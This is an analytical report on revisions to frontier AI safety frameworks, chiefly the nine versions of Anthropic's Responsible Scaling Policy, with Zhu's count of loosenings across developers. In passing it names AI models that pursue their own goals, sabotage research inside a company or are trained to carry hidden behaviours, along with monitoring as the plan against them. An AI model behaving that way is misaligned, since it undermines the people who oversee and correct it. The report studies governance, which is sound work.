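# When safety commitments are only ever loosened: learning or motivated reasoning?

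## What is a safety commitment, and what counts as loosening it?

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train or release, and what to do if it is. These policies cover catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that its makers can no longer control. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such a policy, and four more joined later. Twelve of them had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

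The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

Developers also revise these policies. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions from seven developers and found that most changes to existing commitments loosened them. A developer might leave such a record because it was learning honestly about a new technology or because it was reasoning towards the answer it wanted. To tell which, we need to know what these commitments are and what counts as loosening one.

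### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks are built around a conditional promise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives the general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to implement them.

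X is the capability threshold, which in Karnofsky's example is the ability to advise an attacker on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The model crosses the threshold if its advice gives this person a substantial chance of success, say more than one in ten. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from extracting the advice. It must also guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) well enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

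Nobody can test that threshold directly, since the decisive experiment would have volunteers build and release a weapon. Developers instead run evaluations, most of which are easier than the real task, such as sets of biology questions. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not have crossed it. A cautious developer acts when a model does well, without waiting for proof that it has crossed the threshold. This extra strictness, built into a rule because the risk is uncertain, is called a precautionary margin.

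The last element is the bar for deployment. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient, so the rule's strictness depends largely on a judgement that outsiders do not see.

Some frameworks lack some of these parts. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve included a provision for updating the policy, so revising a framework does not in itself break a promise.

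### Six ways to loosen a commitment

Zhu uses "commitment" for any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, strongly or weakly. A commitment loosens when a revision makes it require less of the developer, and Zhu distinguishes six ways this can happen. The examples below come from revisions Zhu traced, except the one on disclosure, which is invented.

| What changes | Example of a loosening |
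|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI added a footnote: models compressed or fine-tuned from one below its High threshold will ordinarily need no extra safeguards |
| Threshold | Google DeepMind replaced AI progress accelerating "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" with accelerating "from historical rates" |
| Who acts | xAI dropped its commitment to have outside testers attack its safeguards |
| Strength of obligation | Google DeepMind's safety cases (its written arguments that a model is safe enough) went from "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
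| Disclosure | A developer that used to publish full test results now publishes a summary |
| Consequence | Meta's response to a high-risk model went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |

Zhu ranks the strength of an obligation by its verb. "Must", "will" and the plain present tense ("we test every model") are the strongest, followed by "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". Zhu also treats a list that follows "including" as part of the rule, so dropping an item loosens the rule, but treats a list that follows "for example" as only an illustration.

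One rule can move both ways at once. Suppose a developer starts with this:

> Before we release a model that can talk a novice through making a chemical weapon, our own staff will attack its safeguards for two weeks, and we will publish what they find.

A year later the rule reads:

> Before we release or internally use any model that gives a novice meaningful help towards a chemical weapon, we may ask outside specialists to attack its safeguards, and we will report what they find to the government.

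The rule now has a wider scope that includes internal use, and its threshold has dropped from full guidance to meaningful help, so less capable models trigger it. Both changes tighten the rule. The change of tester probably does too, because outside specialists have less stake in a quick release than the developer's own staff. Three other changes loosen it: "will" has become "may", the two weeks have gone, and the public no longer sees the results. The three changes on each side don't balance out, because if the developer never asks the specialists, no test takes place and the wider scope and lower threshold have no effect.

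Zhu counts a commitment that moves both ways as loosened and flags it as mixed. Meta's change in the table is flagged because Meta dropped its outright ban on releasing a high-risk model but now asks for strong additional evidence that the safeguards withstand attack. This convention raises the share counted as loosened by about five percentage points in Zhu's data, which is too little to reverse the overall pattern.

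A more serious limit is that a count treats every loosening as equal. Microsoft moved its regular framework review from every six months to every twelve, and Anthropic removed its commitment to pause training when its safeguards fell short, yet each counts as one loosening. Readers do at least seem able to agree on the direction of a change. When Zhu had a language model classify the same commitments three times, agreement between the runs was about 0.9, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. However, all three runs used Zhu's own rulebook, and no second human took part.

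### Wording and real strictness

How much a rule restricts a developer also depends on things outside its text, including what the models it applies to can do. In 2023, a promise to add safeguards once a model could help novices make weapons required very little of a developer, because no model came close. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how, during 2025, several developers announced that new models had triggered early warnings or that they could not rule out a crossed threshold, and applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. The same rule now required more of them, so a developer that then loosened it might still be taking more precautions than it had two years earlier.

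A developer is most tempted to loosen a rule when it first has to give something up to follow it, which is also when it first learns what the rule involves in practice. Loosening a rule at that point is therefore consistent with both motivated reasoning and learning.

A rule can also loosen without being edited. Stelling and colleagues point to frameworks that measure danger against what competitors already offer. Meta's 2025 framework, for instance, set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so every comparable model that another company releases makes the threshold harder to reach. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 framework compares a model's help to novices in biology and chemistry with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that doesn't change when competitors release new models.

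A developer's practice can also change differently from its written commitments. It might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying the public document, as Stelling and colleagues observe, or do the reverse. Anthropic kept every existing safeguard when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. They had thought a pause unlikely anyway. If they were right, the old commitment was much less strict than it looked. It still had some force, since breaking a public promise damages a developer's reputation, and Williams and Freund think removing the commitment makes the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely.

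Strict wording can make the testing behind it less reliable. Anthropic argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a halt. This argument is convenient for a company that wants a looser rule, but it is plausible. It means that a framework can look strict while the company becomes more lenient in judging whether a threshold has been crossed.

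### Four explanations for a run of loosenings

A developer's revisions form a one-way run if all, or nearly all, of them loosen its safety commitments. Some of those changes may be erosion, which is any loosening that the evidence about the risk does not justify, regardless of why the developer made it. A one-way run could have at least four causes, and each would leave somewhat different traces.

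A developer may loosen a commitment because new evidence has changed its estimate of the risk, or of what reduces the risk. If so, there should be evidence that predates the decision and bears on the particular commitment that changed. For example, a trial in which novices with access to the model did no better at laboratory work than novices without it would support a higher weapons threshold, but would have no bearing on how often the board should receive a report. A developer that is learning should also tighten its commitments when new evidence is unfavorable. How often it should do so depends on how cautious the first version was, since a very cautious rule could be loosened several times in a row without any bias.

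A badly drafted rule can need changing even when nothing new has been learned about the risk. In 2024 Karnofsky, who later led the work on Anthropic's 2026 revision, described work on if-then commitments as prototyping and warned that many of the evaluations and safeguards of the day might look ill-conceived within a year or two. Corrections of this kind should come early in a document's life, and the developer should be able to name the rule's original purpose and show that the new wording serves it at least as well. A possible example comes from the Korean company Naver, whose 2024 framework called for an early evaluation once a system's performance had grown sixfold. The next version replaced that single criterion with separate ones for context, use case and impact. Naver could fairly describe this as fixing a crude measure, while Zhu counts it as a loosening because the fixed trigger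 disappeared. Both descriptions may be right. But careless drafting should produce clauses that are too lax as well as clauses that are too strict, so a developer that only ever finds the overly strict ones is probably not just correcting drafting errors.

Strategic adaptation is loosening for an openly stated reason other than new evidence about the risk, most often the behaviour of competitors. Rivals that spend less on safety can undercut a developer that spends more, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats this as a constant pressure that erodes voluntary commitments. Some frameworks explicitly allow for such loosening. OpenAI's lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection, and OpenAI listed that clause among its announced changes. If a developer is adapting strategically, one would expect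 it to name the competitive reason rather than claim that the danger has shrunk, to loosen after rivals move, and to restore the old rule once they adopt it too. Most such changes are erosion, even when the developer is candid about them, though a developer can reply, as Anthropic has, that falling behind would make things worse by giving less responsible companies the lead.

Motivated reasoning is judging evidence by a standard that shifts with the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. It differs from lying because the person believes the result, and from ignoring evidence because the person may read a great deal and argue with care. The bias comes from scrutinizing unwelcome evidence more than welcome evidence. For example, a safety team might be three weeks from a release date when an evaluation suggests that the new model has crossed a threshold. The team asks whether the questions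 were realistic, whether the scoring was too generous and whether the threshold was sensible. These are good questions, but nobody would have asked them if the model had passed, even though a flawed evaluation can miss a danger as easily as it can report one that isn't there. The team's conclusions therefore drift towards release, even though each step in its reasoning holds up to inspection.

If motivated reasoning were behind a series of revisions that all loosened commitments, the stated reasons would tend to vary from one revision to the next while the direction stayed the same. Only unwelcome test results would prompt reviews of the rule. Changes would cluster before important releases, which Stelling and colleagues single out as a reason for concern. Most of this happens inside the company, so outsiders have only the published explanation, if there is one. Stelling and colleagues argue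 that without it an observer can hardly tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. Even a full explanation is limited evidence, because a developer that had learned something and one that had persuaded itself the change was justified would both write it in good faith.

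## What did Anthropic change in nine versions of its policy?

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023, the longest public series of revisions by any AI developer. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the latest version listed when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) gives reasons for most of the changes, so outsiders can judge whether each reason justifies the change.

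| Version | Main loosenings | Main tightenings | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 15, 2024 | Signs of autonomous replication no longer trigger safeguards; testing interval goes from three months to six; 6× buffer removed | Threshold for AI research added; Anthropic must show that a model is safely below each threshold | A year's experience showed that the rules were too inflexible |
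| 2.1, March 31, 2025 | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped | Threshold added for help to state weapons programs | Fixed levels add needless complexity |
| 2.2, May 14, 2025 | More insiders excluded from the security standard | None | Theft by these insiders adds little risk |
| 3.0, February 24, 2026 | Unilateral promise to pause removed | Risk Reports and a safety Roadmap added | A pause by one developer could make the world less safe |
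| 3.1, April 2, 2026 | AI research threshold takes the harder-to-reach of two readings | None | Clarity |
| 3.2, April 29, 2026 | None | Anthropic's outside trust can call for external reviews | None given |
| 3.3, May 26, 2026 | Direction unclear: novel-weapons threshold and rules on interim risk analyses reworded | | Closer fit to the threat |
| 3.4, July 8, 2026 | AI research threshold narrowed; fewer staff guaranteed the full Risk Reports | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a report | The threshold was hard to define; some information is too sensitive to share widely |

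Anthropic mostly justifies the loosenings by citing its experience of running the policy, arguments about how an attack would unfold and, for the largest revision, the behaviour of competitors. Some of these are good reasons, but almost none of the loosenings rests on new evidence that the models are less dangerous than they looked.

### The starting point

Anthropic (2023) modelled version 1.0 loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, was a set of security and deployment measures, and more dangerous models needed higher levels. Anthropic classified Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2. A later model would need ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

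The replication test was unusually exact. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, such as fine-tuning an open-source model to give it a hidden behaviour, each meant to take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

Anthropic also specified a precautionary margin. It would test a model each time the model's effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing power, grew fourfold. The tests were supposed to trigger at about a sixth of the danger level. A model that fell just short of the trigger at one test would then be at about four sixths of the danger level by the next, leaving some room to continue training during testing. Without the margin, a model just below the danger level at one test could be at almost four times that level by the next.

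If a test triggered before the ASL-3 measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training. It promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause. In a footnote, it excluded other companies' language models from the risk baseline, because a competitor's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one too. Anthropic could imagine a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and then only in consultation with governments.

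### Version 2.0: lessons from a year of use

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) presented the first revision as "more flexible and nuanced". The replication test no longer triggered ASL-3 and became a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would evaluate the model further and speed up its work on stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) explains that the original threshold was meant to provide some trigger while the company developed a better sense of the threat, and that Anthropic now believed these abilities did not call for ASL-3. Learning should produce revised risk estimates like this one, but Anthropic cited no experiment or analysis for the new belief, so readers cannot tell what changed its mind. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained about this,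 and also asked why Anthropic needed more flexibility after a year in which it had presumably learned more about the risk. One answer is that Anthropic learned in the first year how little it could measure, though that explains some of the other changes better than this one.

The longer testing interval came from experience. Anthropic (2026) admits in its update log that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had found that the short interval pushed its teams to test often instead of improving their methods. This is plausible new evidence about testing, because a rushed test can easily miss a dangerous ability. But Anthropic also missed a deadline and then moved it. It could have kept three months for a quick check and allowed six for the thorough one.

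The removal of the 6× buffer is harder to defend. Anthropic disclosed that its evaluations in one domain had never been designed to establish the buffer, and explained that it could not confidently predict the size of its margin with the techniques it had. These admissions are honest, but they don't support the change. If nobody can say how much margin is enough, the cautious response is to keep the old figure as a placeholder or choose a larger one. Anthropic instead replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of how much a model's results might improve before the next round of tests.

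However, version 2.0 also moved the burden of proof. Under version 1.0, a model stayed at ASL-2 unless it triggered a test. Anthropic now had to show that each model was far enough below every threshold, and if it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed. Interpreted strictly, that rule could provide much of the same protection as the old buffer. The rule mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. Someone counting commitments would record the lost buffer as a loosening and the new burden of proof as a tightening, although both address the same problem.

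Some changes in version 2.0 do not appear in its changelog, or appear there under a milder name:

- The promise to manage finances for a pause became a promise to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about the possibility of one.
- Version 1.0 aimed to make theft of an ASL-3 model's weights expensive even for states. Version 2.0 put state programs that specifically target Anthropic outside the standard, and the changelog describes this as clarifying which attackers are in scope.
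- A new footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

The footnote on competitors matters most for what came later. In 2023 Anthropic had written that competitors' models were no excuse. Thirteen months later it reasoned that in such a situation its own contribution to the risk would be small, so it might loosen its rules if it acknowledged the overall level of risk and invested significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Anthropic also removed the emergency clause, which had mentioned a rogue state and consultation with governments. Anthropic said the changelog described only the "most notable" changes, but it left out this footnote, which was the first appearance of the argument on which Anthropic later rebuilt the whole policy.

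### Versions 2.1 and 2.2: a dropped promise and a footnote

Anthropic had never defined ASL-4. In 2023 it explained that it couldn't sensibly specify safeguards for systems nobody had built, so it promised to define the tests for each level before training a model that needed the level below. This promise made it reasonable to start with an unfinished policy. Anthropic weakened the promise in version 2.0, which required the check against ASL-4 thresholds before deploying an ASL-3 model but no longer before training one.

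Version 2.1 dropped that promise. Anthropic's reason, given in the changelog, was that dangerous abilities do not come grouped in neat levels, so defining a whole level at a time would add complexity for no benefit. This is a fair argument about drafting, because a model might become useful to weapons makers long before it could do AI research, or the other way round. Anthropic committed instead to reconsider its full list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also kept a narrower guarantee to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Anthropic states in the changelog that the old promise is gone, but on its update page it calls the revision minor and announces the new commitment without mentioning the one it replaced.

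The same version split the threshold for AI research in two, and Anthropic asked for less at the one it would reach first while committing more firmly at the later one. Version 2.0 had a single threshold for two abilities, automating the work of an entry-level researcher and dramatically accelerating AI progress. For both, Anthropic required ASL-3 security and expected to need more. From version 2.1 on, a model that could replace an entry-level researcher needed only ASL-3 security, plus a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. A model that dramatically accelerated progress needed at least ASL-4 security, which would protect its weights against theft by states.

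Version 2.2 is the shortest revision, and its timing has drawn the most suspicion. It took effect on May 14, 2025, and changed a footnote about which thieves the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Eight days later, Anthropic activated that standard for the first time.

Until then the footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all "sophisticated" insiders. It defined them by access rather than skill, as anyone who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access to them. The standard still covered other employees, but it no longer required protection against the people best placed to steal a model.

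Anthropic argued that its main worry about weapons was large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft of the model. It added that few employees were capable of such theft. For automated AI research, it said the danger was a model sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

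This is an argument about the threat and contains no new facts. Anthropic could have made it in October 2024, when it wrote the narrower exclusion. The argument also has a gap, because a single insider who sold or published the weights would put an unguarded model in many hands at once. In 2023, Anthropic had based its case for ASL-3 security on the harm a stolen model could do.

The dates fit two explanations. The engineers who were about to certify the standard may have read it closely for the first time and found a requirement that made little difference to the risk. Or they may have found that they could not meet the requirement by the release date, and then found reasons why it was unnecessary. Both could be true of the same people. An internal memo arguing that insiders mattered little, written before the release date was set, would favour the first explanation. So would a clause tightened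 because the same reading showed it was too weak, but the changelog for version 2.2 lists none.

### Version 3.0: the end of the unilateral pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the entire previous policy on February 24. Anthropic had previously committed to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever anyone else did, and to stop training if it couldn't. It now separates the plans it expects to carry out regardless of competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it states it cannot follow alone.

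The effect is clearest in the security rules. Version 2.2 required protection against theft by states for any model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. In the current version, Anthropic recommends roughly that standard of protection to the industry, but its own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and search those logs for problems.

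Anthropic kept part of its promise to pause, but only under certain conditions. If it has clear evidence that it is alone in the lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer thinks its lead is significant. If all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it at least matches their precautions. Neither commitment applies when several companies are closely matched and some are careless, which Anthropic thinks is likely.

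In exchange, Anthropic took on new duties. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall risk from its models and whether the benefits justify it. It also publishes a Roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the current policy requires explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy. A Risk Report should also explain the company's reasoning about how much danger remains. If the company is candid, that is more informative than the old policy's disclosure of whether a model had crossed a set threshold.

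Anthropic justifies the change with a collective-action argument. The risk to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence policy. A pause by one company could therefore leave everyone less safe. This argument depends on how close the competitors are, how much Anthropic's safety work depends on having a leading model, and whether a public pause would push governments or other companies to act. Anthropic asserts answers to these questions without trying to measure them.

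Anthropic's reason for the change isn't new evidence about risk, and Anthropic doesn't present it as such. It writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The problem was also already known. In a 2023 footnote, Anthropic mentioned a race to the bottom but drew the opposite conclusion from it, and a 2024 footnote already let it lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without protections. Anthropic would have needed evidence from the sixteen months before the change that this exception was too narrow, but it names none in the policy.

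Version 3.0 is strategic adaptation by the definitions used here, and it shows two of the three expected signs. Anthropic openly named the competitive reason and promised to tighten the policy again if its competitors tightened theirs. The third sign is missing, because Anthropic loosened the policy before competitors had made the move that was supposed to justify this. One can defend the timing as candour, since a company that already expects to break a promise should say so beforehand. But it also means that no observable event had to happen before Anthropic removed the promise, so outsiders have nothing to check the stated reason against.

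Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that the rigid commitments had been a mistake from the start. The policy's history gives him some support. In 2024 Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short of the letter of version 1.0, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. It never managed to specify ASL-4. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher. But it conceded that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that its judgement was more subjective than it would like, which limits how useful a fixed threshold is.

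Crossing the threshold that Anthropic abolished that February would have required little extra work. ASL-3 security was already in place, and Anthropic was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which overlapped heavily with the written case that the threshold called for. The demanding requirement, security against states, belonged to the threshold above. This weakens a more suspicious reading of events, in which Anthropic abolished the threshold just as a model was about to cross it.

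Karnofsky's argument explains only part of the change. Rigidity is a reason to stop listing specific controls and instead ask for a convincing argument that a model is safe. Anthropic had largely done this in version 2.0, which set out the results that safeguards had to achieve and still required a pause if they fell short. A rule such as "we will not train this model until we can show that the risk is acceptable" allows any method that achieves the required outcome. Version 3.0 dropped the strict requirement on the outcome, and Anthropic needs the argument about competitors to justify that.

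Critics also replied that Anthropic's own staff had described the policy as binding, and the early texts support them. In 2023 Anthropic called the ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints", and in the changelog for version 2.0 it reaffirmed its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In its defense, Anthropic announced in every version that the policy would change. But in version 1.0 it said that most updates would be incremental, and the one substantial loosening it described was for an extreme emergency. Someone who read that in 2023 and took a job at Anthropic, or argued that voluntary commitments made regulation less urgent, had good reason to think that competition alone would not lead Anthropic to drop the commitment.

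Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, criticized the rewrite for weakening trust in Anthropic. A promise to pause is valuable mainly because it holds when pausing would hurt the company, so a company that withdraws it as that becomes likely also makes its remaining promises less valuable. This objection stands even if Anthropic is right that pausing alone would do no good. It applies most strongly to the new conditional commitments, because Anthropic itself will judge, often without enough information, whether it is in the lead and whether its competitors' safety measures are strong.

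Williams and Freund judged that a pause had been unlikely anyway, but that dropping the promise made a dangerous release more likely. Both judgements can be right if the old promise would seldom have stopped a training run but gave people inside the company a reason to have safeguards ready before one began.

### The moving threshold for AI research

Since the rewrite, Anthropic has worked most on the definition of its threshold for AI research. The threshold is meant to detect when AI systems speed up the development of their successors enough that dangerous abilities of every kind arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them.

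Anthropic first gave the threshold a number in version 2.0. It estimated that the effective compute of the best models had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to early 2024: 4.2 times from more computing power, 2.8 times from better algorithms and 3 times from improvements after training. A model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of that progress into one, which would mean growth of 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold, in a year. It would also cross the threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely.

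Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that AI had made researchers twice as productive. The second would probably happen earlier, because doubling researchers' output does not double progress if chips or experiments hold them back. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopted the first reading. The company described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the substance, though it acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the changelog. If Anthropic had always meant the first reading, the rule did not loosen, but for readers who had understood it the other way, the threshold became harder to reach.

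Version 3.4 dealt with another case. Suppose easy ideas are running out and, without AI tools, AI progress would have fallen to a third of its old pace, but the tools keep it steady. The tools have then tripled the rate of progress from what it would otherwise have been. Anthropic decided this would not count towards the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and if the overall pace is steady or slowing, there is good reason to expect it to stay that way.

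The current wording gives two ways to cross the threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or the pace of progress could double, relative to both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly caused much of it, in a way that points to further acceleration. In 2024, a thousandfold increase within a year would have been enough, whatever its cause.

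These changes look like a real attempt to define the threshold precisely, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". The concept does need refining, because the old test for acceleration measured only how fast effective compute grew, so a large enough purchase of chips could in principle have met it without any automation. Still, both clarifications whose direction can be determined made the threshold harder to reach. The case excluded in version 3.4 is also not obviously harmless. A company whose AI systems do most of the work of sustaining progress has handed them much of its research, which gives them opportunities for sabotage even if the pace never changes. Anthropic covers that danger separately, under misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, where its own plan is to monitor its systems and report on the risk.

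Anthropic was open about the rewording and gave the new threshold its own heading in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The threshold was still reachable, since Anthropic found in November 2026 that it had been met and activated part of the policy, as reported in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of Financial Times reporting. But meeting the threshold now requires less of Anthropic. Under version 2.2, dramatic acceleration would have required security against states. Under version 3.4, a model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", which means that the conditional promises about competitors apply and that an outside review is required if the public Risk Report leaves out important information.

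### Who gets to check

The smaller revisions of 2026 also changed who oversees Anthropic. Version 3.2 tightened the rules by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review of a Risk Report and by requiring that the Trust approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings. Anthropic gave no reason for this. Companies are under less pressure to explain tightening their rules than loosening them, so a changelog will tend to contain more argument for loosenings than for other changes.

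Version 3.4 then reduced the number of employees guaranteed a complete Risk Report. Previously, everyone with regular clearance would get the unredacted text. Now at least 200 employees must get it, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic's reasons are that some information relevant to the risk is highly sensitive and that the company is growing. These are ordinary security concerns, unrelated to how dangerous the models are.

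The change matters because Anthropic relies on its staff as a check. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The company's leaders, its board or the Trust decide whether a report meets those conditions. Anthropic points out that many employees will have read the full report and can object to the decision. A smaller group means fewer people who could notice a problem, and the policy does not specify how Anthropic will choose the 200. Version 3.4 also allows several outside reviewers to read different parts of a report, so no single reviewer has to see all of it.

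Staff are still better informed than in 2025, though. Under version 2.2, most received only summaries of the safety reports, and a subset saw something close to the full text. Anthropic raised that standard in its 2026 rewrite, then reversed part of the increase within five months. The rule on staff access in version 3.4 is therefore looser than in the version before it, but stricter than a year earlier.

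## Do other AI developers' revisions also loosen?

Other developers also loosen their existing commitments more often than they tighten them. Zhu counted 189 changes to these by the six developers other than Anthropic, and 127 of the changes (67%) were loosenings. But that figure leaves out new commitments. If every new commitment counted as a tightening, loosenings would make up only 40% of the six developers' changes. The answer therefore depends a good deal on how much weight new commitments are given.

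### How Zhu counted the changes

Zhu collected the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the Seoul summit. Seven of them had released at least two versions, for a total of nineteen revisions, and Zhu traced twelve of those in full. For each commitment in an older version, Zhu looked for the passage on the same subject in the newer one. A commitment could be unchanged in substance, tightened, weakened, removed, or moved to another document or a non-binding section. The last three count as loosening. Zhu then searched the newer version for new commitments.

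This produced 710 entries. Developers changed 306 existing commitments in substance and loosened 230 of them, or 75%. Loosenings outnumbered tightenings in nine of the twelve revisions. Across all twelve, developers loosened about 43% of the 536 commitments in the older versions, tightened 14% and left the rest substantively unchanged.

Zhu also asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of a revision would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. xAI published no account of any of its revisions. The other developers published accounts of revisions that made 392 changes, including additions. They clearly identified 140 of these changes, mentioned 134 only vaguely, and left out the other 118. One vague mention is in Microsoft's changelog, which refers to "adjusting the update cadence" without saying that regular reviews became half as frequent.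 Overall, 30% of the changes went unmentioned, or 64% if vague mentions are counted as silence.

Under the strict reading, developers were silent about 70% of their loosenings and 52% of their tightenings. Under the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers therefore left out loosenings altogether about as often as tightenings, but described loosenings more vaguely. Zhu does not conclude that they were hiding anything, because the people who write changelogs may just want to promote new measures. Either way, people who rely on the changelogs will tend to think the frameworks are stricter than they are.

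The study's main weakness is that it had only one human coder, Zhu. An Anthropic Claude model did the initial coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45 and changing one. Claude models also did the later checks, and Zhu settled the disputes.

The finding on direction held up much better under these checks than the finding on silence. When Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, the share of loosenings fell only from 77% to 75%, but the lenient rate of silence fell from 53% to 30%. Two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu on how commitments had changed. Their agreement with Zhu on whether the developer had announced a change was about 0.6, below the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require for even tentative conclusions.

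The twelve revisions Zhu traced also leave out the second version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which might have lowered the total. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes that version as setting out "stronger security protocols". The other six omitted revisions are all Anthropic's.

### Do new commitments make up for lost ones?

The 75% figure covers only existing commitments, so it leaves out the 173 that developers added. If each addition counted as a tightening, loosenings would be 230 of 479 changes, or 48%. Zhu does not report this second figure, which is this report's own calculation from Zhu's counts. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for each revision.

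| Revision | Loosened | Tightened | Added | Loosened, as a share of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 59% |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 65% |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 71% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 53% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 22% |
| Meta 2, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 14% |
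| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 43% |
| Naver 2.0, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 46% |
| xAI, February 2025 (draft) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 50% |
| xAI, December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11% |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 55% |

(The rows add up to 480 because Zhu's table lists one more tightening than the text. The share is 48% either way.)

Counted this way, loosenings are a majority in six revisions instead of nine. Much of the difference comes from Meta, which replaced its framework with a far longer one and supplied a third of all the additions. Without Meta, the overall share would be 55%. Zhu probably also overcounts Naver's additions. Only a summary page of Naver's 2024 framework survives in English, so some commitments that look new may not be.

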